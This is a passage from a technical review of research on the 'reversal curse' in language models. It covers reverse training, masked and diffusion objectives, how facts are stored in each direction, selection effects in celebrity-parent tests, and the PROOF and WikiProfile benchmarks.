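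In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) ask why models don't apply the rule that husbands have wives to new couples, when ordinary text states so many facts in both orders that it should be enough to teach the rule. They first replaced names with a single embedding for each entity. They then trained a standard transformer on both directions of every fact about one group of entities, but only one direction of each fact about a second group. The model did well on the missing directions, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking) between 0.81 and 0.98. These scores are somewhat flattering because they are the best results on the test facts from any point in three million training steps. They still show that a network trained only on next-token prediction can learn to reverse facts.

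Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, with each token shared by ten entities, like first names and surnames among people. Reverse accuracy fell to 0.0% whatever the depth of the network. They suggest two causes. One is that the network reads an entity's name in its lower layers and produces it in its upper layers, and nothing makes the two representations match, so it never connects the Bob it reads about with the Bob it writes. They call this inconsistency. The other, entanglement, concerns names that look alike. If $a$ and $b$ are the internal representations of two people, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the patterns of activity that their names set off in the layer before, then one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $a$ by

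$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}.$$

The first term is the change needed to reduce the loss. The second comes from learning about the other person and is zero only if the patterns do not overlap.

To test the first idea, Wang and Sun trained a network to predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name. This network did learn to reverse. It got worse with more layers and with more people per name, as they would expect from entanglement, and adding a memory layer that keeps similar names apart helped a lot. The same layer did not help a standard transformer, so inconsistency seems to be the main obstacle. Wang and Sun say their design works only because they knew in advance where in the network each entity's representation would form.

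### Training on reversed text

If the direction of the text is the cause, changing it should change what a model can recall. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each document twice, once as normal and once backwards. It tested several kinds of reversal. One reversed the order of all the words, so "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" became "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". Another reversed the word order but kept names intact. A third cut the text into random pieces of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the pieces.

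They used the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, in which the name comes first, and gave the model all six facts about a person. These were its scores, in percent:

| Extra training text | Full name | Last name only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| All words reversed | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Reversed with names intact | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| Random pieces reversed | 99.8 | 1.1 |

A model that had seen "Forger Briar Anya" after the facts could give the surname almost every time. It could not give the full name, because that begins with "Anya", which came only after "Briar" in the reversed text. A model that had seen the name intact had the opposite problem, because it could not produce "Forger" without first writing "Anya Briar". If the models had learned which person the facts belong to, they should have been able to give either part of the name. They seem instead to have learned which token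 comes next in a particular context, as the loss argument predicts. The failure of word reversal on full names also supports Kitouni and colleagues' point about names with several tokens.

None of the models could name a person from a birth date alone. In the reversed biographies, the name comes after all six facts, and Golovneva and colleagues think the model had associated the name with all six together. So even with reversed text, a model learns to answer from contexts like those it has seen.

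Training on random pieces helped in both directions on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved from 0% to 99% at giving names from descriptions, and from 4% to 70% at giving descriptions from names. The gains for real celebrities were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and gave each ten attempts to name the child of a celebrity's parent. The models named the child correctly for 3.9% of the parents after ordinary training, and for 10.4% after the best kind of reverse training. Reversal did little harm to performance on nine standard benchmarks, where the model trained on random pieces averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for an ordinary model trained for equally long on twice as much text.

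### Filling in blanks

Some models, like BERT, learn by restoring hidden words. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GLM, a model family that supports both this kind of training and ordinary next-token prediction. They fine-tuned the same models in both ways on the same texts about celebrities, which put the name first. After training on next-token prediction, the versions with 2 and 10 billion parameters got 0% of the reverse questions right. After training to restore hidden stretches of text, they got 88% and 74%. Only the form of training differed, so this is a clean test of the objective. Lv and colleagues also adapted Llama models to restore hidden text, which raised the models' reverse accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

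The share of text hidden during training also matters, according to Kitouni and colleagues. BERT's training hides a fixed 15% of tokens, so part of a long name usually stays visible and makes the rest easy to guess. Kitouni and colleagues instead varied the share at random between 0% and 100%. On a task with arbitrary pairs of keys and values, a model trained with a fixed share scored 21% in the forward direction and 22% in reverse, while a model trained with a variable share scored 100% in both. Adding reversed tokens to next-token training still left the reverse score at zero.

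They also tried to recover the full names of 10,000 invented people from their birth dates, and variable hiding reached 68% accuracy. Reverse training had failed on the same kind of question, though Golovneva and colleagues used ten times as many people. One likely reason for the better result is that random hiding sometimes leaves the birth date visible and removes most of the other facts, so the model practices predicting from little more than the date. Reverse accuracy kept rising long after direct accuracy reached 100%, perhaps because such examples are rare.

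Masked diffusion models use the same idea to generate text, starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several rounds. Researchers usually attribute these models' better performance on reverse questions to seeing both sides of a blank, but Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that this explanation is incomplete. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to fill a blank that comes before B. A reverse question puts the blank after B, an arrangement the model may never have seen.

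Their answer involves two parts of a one-layer model. The contribution of B, at position $j$, to the score of A in a blank at position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}.$$

The weight $Y_{A,B}$ stores how strongly B suggests A, regardless of their positions. The attention $\alpha_{i,j}$, which does depend on position, determines how much of that stored evidence reaches the blank. Jeon and colleagues prove that every example with A hidden and B visible raises $Y_{A,B}$. This weight corresponds to the bottom-left cells in the toy table, which next-token training on "A is B" never reaches. They also show that, under the position scheme most current models use, the attention scores for a blank before B and a blank after B are positively correlated. For distances of up to 50 tokens, the correlation is at least 0.337 on average. A blank after B therefore tends to draw on the same weight as a blank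 before it.

The result about attention assumes that certain internal quantities follow convenient statistical distributions, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has established this for practical models. Trained one-layer models do show the patterns that the theory predicts, and there are signs of them in LLaDA and Dream, two masked diffusion models with several billion parameters.

### One stored fact or two

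A model that answers in both directions might have learned a single fact linking A and B, or two separate facts. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary next-token prediction with two methods that hide some of the words. In the first, a BERT-style model fills in the blanks. In the second, an autoregressive model reads a copy of the sentence with some words hidden, then learns to produce the full sentence. On one of their data sets, they trained small models from scratch. On the others, they used BERT-large for the first method and Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, for the second. Most training facts appeared in both orders. The rest appeared in only one, and the researchers tested the models on the reverse.

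Next-token prediction scored close to zero throughout. The middle columns of this table show reverse accuracy for the other two methods. For the last column, the researchers repeated the training but never hid the source entity, which is where the fact starts.

| Data | Filling in blanks | Hidden copy, then full sentence | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
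| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Differences between the middle columns may come from the models as much as from the methods, but the result in the last column is clear. The models could see the whole sentence and had to restore other words in it, but this was not enough without practice in predicting the source.

The researchers also varied which parts of the three-token facts they hid. For the second method, hiding the source was enough to get some reversals. The models that fill in blanks succeeded reliably only if training hid both the source and the target, the entity at the other end of the fact. In another experiment, the researchers left the target visible in every training example and then asked for it in the direct order. The model scored 0%. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that developers often train chat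 models only on the answers in example conversations, not the questions. Names that appear only in the questions may therefore remain hard for these models to produce.

The models that did reverse statements had learned more than a loose association between two words. After learning "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model that only linked the two words might complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". None of the tested models ever did this.

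Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the models store a fact and its reverse together. For 20 facts, they compared the models' internal activity on direct and reverse questions, recorded at the place where each model produces its answer. If the model stored both directions together, a fact and its reverse should look more alike than two unrelated facts. The two were not similar, and in the models that fill in blanks, the reverse resembled an unrelated fact. The researchers also subtracted the activity for each reverse question from the activity for the direct one, and trained a simple linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In the Gemma-type models, the classifier could not distinguish true reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the models that fill in blanks, it mostly confused true reversals with pairs of facts about the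 same source. The researchers conclude that both methods probably store the two directions as separate entries.

This evidence is suggestive at best. A linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection, as they acknowledge. They also measured the model's activity at a point where it is about to write B in one case and A in the other, so the activity would probably differ even if both answers came from one stored fact.

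Better evidence for separate entries comes from experiments that change a model's knowledge. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) first traced how LLaDA retrieves a fact. They hid the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored parts of its normal activity to see which brought the answer back. The first layer combines the visible entity with the wording of the relation, and the next few layers use this combination to find the fact. The combination differs between direct and reverse questions, and even between two wordings of the same question. Methods that rewrite a fact in one direction had left reverse answers unchanged in diffusion language models. Guo and colleagues therefore edited each direction separately, and accuracy on reverse questions about the edited facts rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA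 and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

The shared weight in Jeon and colleagues' theory does not contradict this. The model uses $Y_{A,B}$ for every question that gives B and asks for A, wherever the blank is, and a different weight, $Y_{B,A}$, to go from A to B. Training with hidden words raises both weights, but the theory does not require the model to join them into a single fact.

### What small models cannot settle

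The results on hidden words and reversed text mostly favour the loss argument, in both Zhu and colleagues' version and Kitouni and colleagues'. It correctly predicts which changes to training will work, including the odd result that a model can learn someone's surname but not their full name. The stronger claim, that a model must be trained on a reverse question to answer it, is harder to defend. Wang and Sun's models without names and the networks that Kim and colleagues trained on connected facts are counterexamples. The loss doesn't train the reverse direction, but a network sometimes learns it anyway if its representations of an entity as input and as output are tied closely enough. The identity bridge seems to work this way too, and the trouble that Ma and colleagues had with longer names is what Wang and Sun would expect.

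The results are not fully explained even in small models. Coda-Forno and colleagues used three-token facts in which each entity was also a single token, but next-token prediction failed on them. Their sentences had random extra tokens at either end, and Wang and Sun trained for an unusually long time. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested this. BERT's success with a fixed share of hidden words also seems to conflict with the failure that Kitouni and colleagues reported, though BERT-large had been pretrained on ordinary text.

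The evidence from fine-tuning and influence estimates shows how large autoregressive models behave, but not how they store facts. The proofs cover networks with one layer or less, and the studies of storage looked at models with at most about 8 billion parameters that had learned by filling in hidden words. We therefore cannot tell from this work whether a leading chatbot that answers both "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and its reverse stores the fact once or separately for each direction.

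## Direct and reverse questions put to released models

Outsiders can rarely retrain a leading chatbot or look inside it, but they can ask it both the direct and the reverse question and compare the answers. This tests the systems people use, on facts they might look up. However, as in the earlier example of Tom Cruise and his mother, the tester doesn't know how often a fact appeared in each order in the training data. GPT-4 may miss a reverse question because no sentence used that order, or because too few did for the model to learn from them. The tester also has to assume which order is more common when labeling one question "direct" and the other "reverse".

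### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their mothers and fathers. This produced 1,573 child-parent pairs, or 79% of a possible 2,000. For each parent, they then asked GPT-4 ten times to name a child, and counted a success if at least one answer was the celebrity. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs.

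The researchers gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each question because it might name a brother or sister of the celebrity, which would also be correct. The extra attempts may not have made much difference. A figure caption in the paper lists GPT-4's score on the same questions as 28%, with no explanation of how it was calculated. If this is the average success rate of single attempts, which is how they scored GPT-3.5, for most questions GPT-4 named the celebrity either in most of its attempts or in none.

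### Keeping only the pairs a model got right

The 1,573 pairs are the ones for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Its direct score on them is therefore 100% by construction, which is why Berglund and colleagues left that score out of their chart. Choosing pairs this way creates a gap between the direct and reverse scores even when direction makes no difference.

Suppose a model is equally good in both directions. Out of 1,000 pairs of questions, it always gets both questions right in 300 pairs and both wrong in 100. In the other 600, it has a 50% chance of getting each question right, independent of its result on the other.

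| Type of pair | Pairs | Direct question right | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Right half the time | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Never right | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 450 |

The model scores 60% on the direct questions, and it would also score 60% on the reverse questions if the tester asked all 1,000. But a tester who keeps only the 600 pairs with a correct direct answer will get a direct score of 100% and a reverse score of 75%. The 25-point gap comes entirely from luck, because the model would also score 75% if the tester asked the same 600 direct questions again. If the tester had instead kept the pairs with a correct reverse answer, the gap would favour the reverse direction. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing pairs without looking at the model's answers, or by asking the direct questions a second time and using the new score.

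In their abstract, Berglund and colleagues compare 79% with 33%, which avoids the automatic 100% but uses two different sets of pairs. The first figure covers all 2,000 possible pairs, while the second covers only the 1,573. GPT-4 named the celebrity for about 519 of the 1,573 parents. Its reverse score on the full set would therefore be between 26%, if it failed on all 427 missing pairs, and 47%, if it succeeded on all of them. Both are far below 79%, so selection exaggerates the gap on the 1,573 pairs but cannot explain all of it.

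### Refusals and base models

Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known the answer and withheld it. Berglund and colleagues point out that OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. A celebrity's mother is more private than the celebrity, so this training could affect the reverse questions more. In their prompt, they also instructed the model to answer "I don't know" if it did not know, and gave as an example a question about Kathy Pratt, who is not famous. The example may have led GPT-4 to answer "I don't know" when asked about other unfamiliar names, which appear mostly in the reverse questions. They say that the score seems to depend on the prompt, and that a slightly different one might raise it.

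To check for refusals, they tested the same pairs on Llama-1 base models. A base model has only been through pretraining, so it hasn't been trained to follow instructions or protect anyone's privacy. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct name, and every model did much better at naming the parent than the child. Refusals therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

This check also reduces the selection problem, because Llama's own answers did not determine which pairs went into the test, but it does not remove the problem. If GPT-4 could name someone's mother, that fact probably appears often on web pages with the child's name first, and the Llama models learned from similar pages. The scoring also favours the direct question. A person has one mother but may have several children, and a model that has learned three siblings' names equally well can give each a probability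 of at most a third. GPT-4 had ten attempts to name the celebrity, but the Llama models were scored on the celebrity's name alone.

### Obscure names and unequal questions

The two names in each pair also differ in how often they appear in text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined OLMo, a model with public training data, at six points during its training. The model's probability of recalling a fact rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times the fact occurred in the data. Tom Cruise's name surely appears on far more pages than Mary Lee Pfeiffer's. GPT-4 might therefore fail on the reverse question because it hardly recognises her name, regardless of which name comes first in the sentences that mention her.

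Berglund and colleagues favour a slightly different explanation, which is that few sentences put the parent before the celebrity. The two explanations are hard to separate with real people. Pairs of famous people, such as Kirk and Michael Douglas, would remove the difference in familiarity, but text about them probably also comes in both orders. Invented facts separate the explanations better, because the model has seen neither the name nor the description before training begins.

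The two questions also use different words, since one asks for a mother or father and the other for a child, but this seems to matter less. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) compared models trained on facts about parents and children that varied in whose name came first and which word described the relation. The order of the names largely determined which questions the models could answer, and the relation word had little effect. However, a model whose training data mostly used the word "child" had trouble with some questions in the trained direction, because it could not tell whether the parent was a mother or a father.

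Some reversed questions assume more than the original fact states. Jeon and colleagues warn that swapping A and B does not always produce a valid question, and that a test built this way may measure whether a model reverses statements when it shouldn't.

The number of attempts can also change the result. Golovneva and colleagues ran their celebrity test in both directions. With one attempt, their ordinary model named 1.6% of the parents and 0.9% of the children. With ten attempts, it named 3.9% of each, though scores this low leave little room for a gap.

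### Texts that come in only one order

Some texts, such as *Pride and Prejudice*, have their sentences in the same order in almost every copy, so their order in the training data is hardly in doubt. Between June and September 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sentences from Jane Austen's six novels and asked for the next or the previous sentence. They used 2,873 sentence pairs from *Pride and Prejudice* alone. They also asked for the missing first character of 2,244 four-character Chinese idioms and, for 233 pairs of lines from poems, gave one line and asked for the other. They report that both models did poorly when working backwards. The items came from published texts, not from a list of the model's correct answers, so the selection effect does not arise.

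In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line of the American national anthem follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", and it answered correctly. When they asked which line comes just before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", it wrongly gave the line about the rockets' red glare, which comes two lines before.

Reciting a text backwards is a different task from answering a question about a person, and people also find it hard. Berglund and colleagues note that we say the alphabet more slowly in reverse, and that psychologists have repeatedly found backward recall harder than forward recall. But they know of no human effect as extreme as the one in their fine-tuned models. The tests with novels and poems show that large released models have trouble reproducing text in reverse, but they don't measure how often this trouble affects the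 facts that people ask chatbots about.

### Many facts and eighteen models

In a newer test covering a much wider range of facts, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (*PROOF*, 2026) asked 18 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) about 1,272 facts in both directions. The facts come from the public database Wikidata, which also determines which entity counts as the subject, so the direct question may not follow the order in which text usually states the fact.

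The researchers used multiple-choice questions with up to ten possible answers, plus the options "I don't know" and "No correct option". They turned thinking off. The multiple-choice format handles questions with several valid answers, because a model only has to find the correct one on the list. The researchers chose the facts without regard to which ones the tested models could answer.

If a model answers only the direct question correctly for $b$ facts, and only the reverse question for $c$ facts, the gap between its two scores is

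$$d = \frac{b - c}{n},$$

where $n$ is 1,272. The largest gap in favour of direct questions was 7.15 percentage points, for Ministral-8B from the French company Mistral. This corresponds to a surplus of 91 facts. At the other extreme, IBM's granite-3.3-8b did 6.92 points better on reverse questions. For twelve models, the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for their advantage on direct questions. Granite was the only model with an interval entirely below zero. The other five could have had no gap at all.

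The best model overall, Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba, had a gap of only 0.94 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 3.93. If the researchers calculated the interval in the standard way for paired data, its width implies that the model got roughly 370 facts, almost 30% of the set, right in one direction only. The gap would then be small because the two kinds of failure nearly cancelled out, not because the model answered consistently. A tester who wants to know whether a model can use a fact in both directions therefore needs $b$ and $c$ separately, not just their difference.

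The format may also partly explain the small gaps. The models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned could often pick the right name from a list when they could not produce it, and Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were harder for released models only when there were no options to choose from. PROOF measures recognition, so it could miss a large difference in recall. The wrong options for a direct question may also be easier to rule out than those for its reverse, for example if one list contains cities and the other contains people.

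The answers also depended on how willing the models were to guess. Qwen2.5-7B chose "I don't know" for most questions and got 6.6% right overall, below the 8.6% expected from random choice. If a model chooses "I don't know" more often in one direction, its accuracy gap partly reflects that. Merely making the instruction more concise lowered the overall accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B by 26.5 points, several times the largest gap between directions. Chetvergov and colleagues say their results establish a difference between directions but do not explain it.

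### Reading a direction from a sentence

Some recent tests vary the direction of a question without testing stored facts. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, gave five small models a sentence and asked how one entity in it was related to the other. One sentence mentions "Niels Bohr and his son Aage". The model has to choose from "child", "father" and an unrelated option, once for the relation from Aage to Niels and once for the reverse. The prompt contains the answer, so a model could choose correctly without having heard of the Bohrs.

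The 5,457 sentences come from two existing collections, FewRel and TekGen. The researchers called one entity the head and the other the tail, and compared F1 scores in the two directions, averaged over models, relations and two versions of the prompt. F1 combines the share of a model's answers for a relation that were right with the share of that relation's cases that it found. The researchers also repeated the test with the names replaced by XXX and YYY.

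| Sentences | Names | Head to tail | Tail to head | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel | Original | 35.0 | 54.1 | 0.00001 |
| FewRel | Masked | 34.5 | 45.8 | 0.04 |
| TekGen | Original | 56.4 | 54.6 | 0.75 |
| TekGen | Masked | 59.9 | 47.0 | 0.003 |

On FewRel, the models did better from tail to head. On TekGen, they showed no clear difference between directions with the original names, but did better from head to tail when the researchers masked the names. The effect of direction therefore depends on the dataset.

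Problems with the test make even this hard to interpret. On FewRel, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored below 3 in both directions when the prompt did not define the relations. Random choice among three options should do much better, so something other than direction must have gone wrong. The answer key is also debatable. It gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels, which makes sense if it means "Aage is the child of Niels". But under Wikidata's definition of "child", which some of the prompts include, the subject has the object as a child, so Niels would be Aage's son. A model that follows this definition would choose "father" and be scored as wrong.

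### Counting from the end of a list

Models can also have trouble going backwards through a list in the prompt. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of letters or words and asked for the item at a given position, counting from the beginning or the end. With 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B got 83.9% right when counting from the beginning and 16.1% from the end. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from earlier in 2026, misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time.

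The name and the pattern resemble the reversal curse, but the cause must be different. The reversal curse concerns facts in a model's weights, and models can usually reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Here the whole list is in the prompt and the models still fail. Nor does the order of training sentences explain it, since the researchers make up a new list each time. The difficulty lies in working out a position. In a list of $L$ items, the $n$th from the end is number

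$$L - n + 1$$

from the beginning, so the third from the end of 20 letters is the eighteenth letter. The models could do part of this task. Qwen3.5-9B counted the items in the lists without error, which rules out a simple inability to count.

Zhang and colleagues speculate that a model marks each item with its number as it processes the list. It could then look up the fifth item directly, but to find the fifth from the end it would have to subtract one position from another. Thinking helped the larger models, as we would expect if the missing step is arithmetic. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score across four kinds of position question rose from 63% to 94% with up to 256 tokens of thinking, and most of the improvement was on backward questions. The two smallest models improved little or got slightly worse.

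A model asked for the line before a given line of a song may answer wrongly because it has trouble with positions, even when the lyrics are in the prompt. When the lyrics are not in the prompt, the model may also be unable to recall the line.

### Why the gaps are smaller than in fine-tuning

Models fine-tuned on isolated facts in one order almost never answer the reverse question, but GPT-4 named the celebrity for a third of the parents, and no model in PROOF had a gap of more than about seven points. The most likely reason is that pretraining data contains most well-known facts in both orders, sometimes in one document. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a text that states that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, and then continues, "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova later became...".

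Golovneva and colleagues add that the frequency of facts follows Zipf's law, a pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. A fact that appears only once can appear in only one order. A simple calculation shows how quickly this changes with repetition. Suppose that each sentence stating a fact has a probability $q$ of using the less common order, independently of the others. The probability that all $k$ sentences use the more common order is

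$$(1 - q)^k.$$

If $q$ is 20%, a fact stated once has an 80% chance of appearing only in the common order, but a fact stated ten times has an 11% chance. If $q$ is only 1%, as it might be for celebrities and their little-known parents, the chance is still 90% for a fact stated ten times and 37% for one stated a hundred times. These values of $q$ are invented, and websites that copy from each other would make facts that appear in only one order more common than calculated here. But the calculation shows why a test about celebrities' parents could find a much larger gap than a test with a broad mix of facts.

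This explanation fits the experiments of Coda-Forno and colleagues, where models needed practice in predicting the source entity. Ordinary text provides that practice whenever it states the fact in the other order. The format of PROOF probably also accounts for some of the difference. The links between real facts, which helped the models of Lampinen and colleagues make some reversals, may contribute too.

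None of the tests on released models measured how often each order occurred in the training data. Other researchers have located every mention of particular entities in the training data of two open models, GPT-J and Bloom, and Berglund and colleagues suggest using such records to find facts that appear in only one order. If the explanation is right, the models should do far worse on reverse questions about those facts than on reverse questions about equally common facts that appear in both orders.

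## Telling stored facts from facts a model can recall

A model that fails a reverse question about a real fact may not have the fact in its weights at all. To check, Calderon and colleagues give the model a passage like the one in which it probably learned the fact, and see whether it can finish the sentence. If it can, but then fails a plain question, they conclude that its weights hold the fact but the model didn't recall it when asked. Training records can't show whether the fact is stored, because a model doesn't retain everything in its training data.

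### Ten questions for each fact

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In the completion task, the model gets the page's text up to the bassist's name and has to continue it. The contextual question gives the same text but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist. The researchers included this question because chat models may continue a text plausibly without stating the fact. The passages average 116 words.

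The other eight come without the passage. They are the direct and reverse questions described earlier, in two wordings each, and their multiple-choice forms. The direct question asks who formed the band with the three former members of Friends Again, and the reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with them. The contextual question has no reverse version, because the passage would often contain the answer.

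The researchers collected eight responses to each question from 13 models, with and without thinking, for more than four million responses in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the questions, graded them. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. If the grader marks $c_q$ responses to question $q$ as correct and $i_q$ as incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

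Responses that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong do not count, so a question with three correct responses, one incorrect response and four unclear ones scores 0.75.

A model encodes a fact $f$ if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the passage, which form the set $E_f$. It knows the fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on all four open questions, which form the set $Q_f$:

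$$\text{encodes } f: \ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f: \ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The multiple-choice questions play no part in either rule. The researchers always test encoding without thinking, so that the model can't work out the answer in writing, but they test knowledge both ways. This gives five profiles:

| Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Profile |
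|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Direct recall |
| Yes | No | Yes | Recall with thinking |
| Yes | No | No | Recall failure |
| No | No | Yes | Inference without encoding |
| No | No | No | Encoding failure |

Fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without thinking but not encoded, and the researchers left these out.

To see how the rules work, take an invented fact: Edith Marlowe founded a newspaper called the *Tarn Observer*. The passage mentions the newspaper first, so the direct question asks for Marlowe. Suppose a model gets these results, where 5/1 means five correct and one incorrect response:

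| Question | Without thinking | Grade | With thinking | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 5/1 | 0.83 | not tested | |
| Contextual question | 4/4 | 0.50 | not tested | |
| Direct, close to the source | 7/1 | 0.88 | 8/0 | 1.00 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 6/2 | 0.75 | 7/1 | 0.88 |
| Reverse, close to the source | 3/5 | 0.38 | 6/2 | 0.75 |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 4/4 | 0.50 | 5/2 | 0.71 |

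The fact counts as encoded because the model passes the completion task, although it narrowly fails the contextual question. Without thinking, the model fails both reverse questions, so the fact doesn't count as known. With thinking, it passes all four questions, so the profile is recall with thinking. One more wrong answer to the last question would give 5/3, which still passes. Two more would give 4/4 and change the profile to a recall failure, even though the model almost always names Marlowe when asked who founded the newspaper.

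### How much models store and how much they recall

The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for two leading models from 2025 and for the largest and smallest models in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
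| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98.1% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95.3%. Without thinking, Gemini encoded but could not recall 25.8% of all the facts, and GPT-5 33.7%. The larger Gemma 3 models encoded far more facts than the smallest one but also had more recall failures. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy, and that making models larger does not necessarily remove it.

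Part of this gap comes from the rules, since a model needs to pass only one test to encode a fact but four to know it. Suppose the passage made no difference and a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six tests. It would encode $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$ of the facts but know only $0.8^4 = 41\%$. Real results for the same fact are surely related, which makes the effect smaller. The direct questions alone are a fairer measure of what the passage contributes. GPT-5 passed both of them for 82.9% of the facts it encoded.

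The passage may also help a model guess. If the passage names a band's other members, its city and its year of formation, a model may infer the bassist without having stored the sentence. The researchers excluded answers that seemed easy to guess, and turning thinking off prevents a model from reasoning in writing. But a network can combine clues without writing anything down, so the encoding figures could be somewhat too high. The figures are not sensitive to the threshold, though. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when a grade had to exceed 0.99.

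The same comparison suggests why models do badly on obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues sorted the facts by how often people visited the Wikipedia page and compared the top and bottom fifths. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. They infer that rare facts are mostly stored but hard for the model to recall.

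This is true of most of the rare facts, but encoding scores can't differ by many points when both are close to 100%. Gemini failed to encode 0.5% of the popular facts and 5.5% of the rare ones, which is eleven times the rate. Of the facts it had encoded, it failed to recall 15.4% of the popular ones and 36.7% of the rare ones, which is only 2.4 times the rate. Popularity therefore still affects storage strongly, but storage failures are too uncommon in this model to explain most of its errors. All the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour in training data, so truly obscure facts may be missing much more often.

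### Recognising an answer in the other direction

All but one of the 13 models recalled fewer encoded facts when asked in reverse. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 82.9% for the direct questions. Combining these figures with the share it knew in both directions gives a rough breakdown of its encoded facts:

| | Passed reverse | Failed reverse |
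|---|---|---|
| Passed direct | 65% | 18% |
| Failed direct | 9% | 8% |

The nine-point gap therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 also failed many direct questions. For about one encoded fact in eleven, it could answer only the reverse questions.

Looking only at encoded facts could favour direct questions, because the tasks that decide whether a fact is encoded have the same answer as the direct questions. Calderon and colleagues repeated the comparison on all the facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people and places, and reverse questions were still harder. Rewording made no significant difference, so a change of wording is unlikely to explain the gap.

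When the models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without the reverse association should do poorly in any format. They therefore think that the models have the reverse association and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall it.

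This argument has a gap, because a model with only a one-way association could produce exactly these results. Like the models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned, a model that can only get from a band to its first venue could check each band on the list and pick the one that played at the Boardwalk. It also goes from Oasis to the Boardwalk to answer the direct question, so both multiple-choice questions use the same stored link. We would therefore expect similar scores, with any remaining difference coming from how tempting the wrong options are.

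Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, show that this kind of check works on real facts. They wanted to train small models to name people's children, using larger models as teachers. The teachers, four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rarely named a true child when they had to complete a sentence such as "Susana Dosamantes's child is". So Seo and Lim gave them candidate children $c$ and measured how strongly each one led to the parent $p$:

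$$\kappa(p, c) = \frac{1}{n_p} \log P(p \mid \text{“}c\text{'s parent is”}),$$

where $n_p$ is the number of tokens in the parent's name. They averaged this score over the teachers and chose the child with the highest score. The model never has to produce the child's name. It only has to predict the parent, in the direction it knows.

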